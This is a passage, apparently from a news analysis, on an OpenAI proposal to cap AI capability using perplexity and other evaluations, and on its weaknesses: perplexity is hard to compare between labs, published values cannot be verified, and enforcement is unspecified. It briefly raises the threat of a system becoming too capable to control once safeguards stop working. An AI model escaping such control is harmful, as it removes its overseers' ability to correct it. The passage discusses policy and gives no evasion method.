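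To set such limits, developers would need to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is calculated from the loss, which developers can forecast well but which is a poor guide to any particular ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

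The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits. The limits would also have to take effect before a system became too capable to control, so someone would have to predict, from perplexity and other test results, when the other safeguards would stop working.
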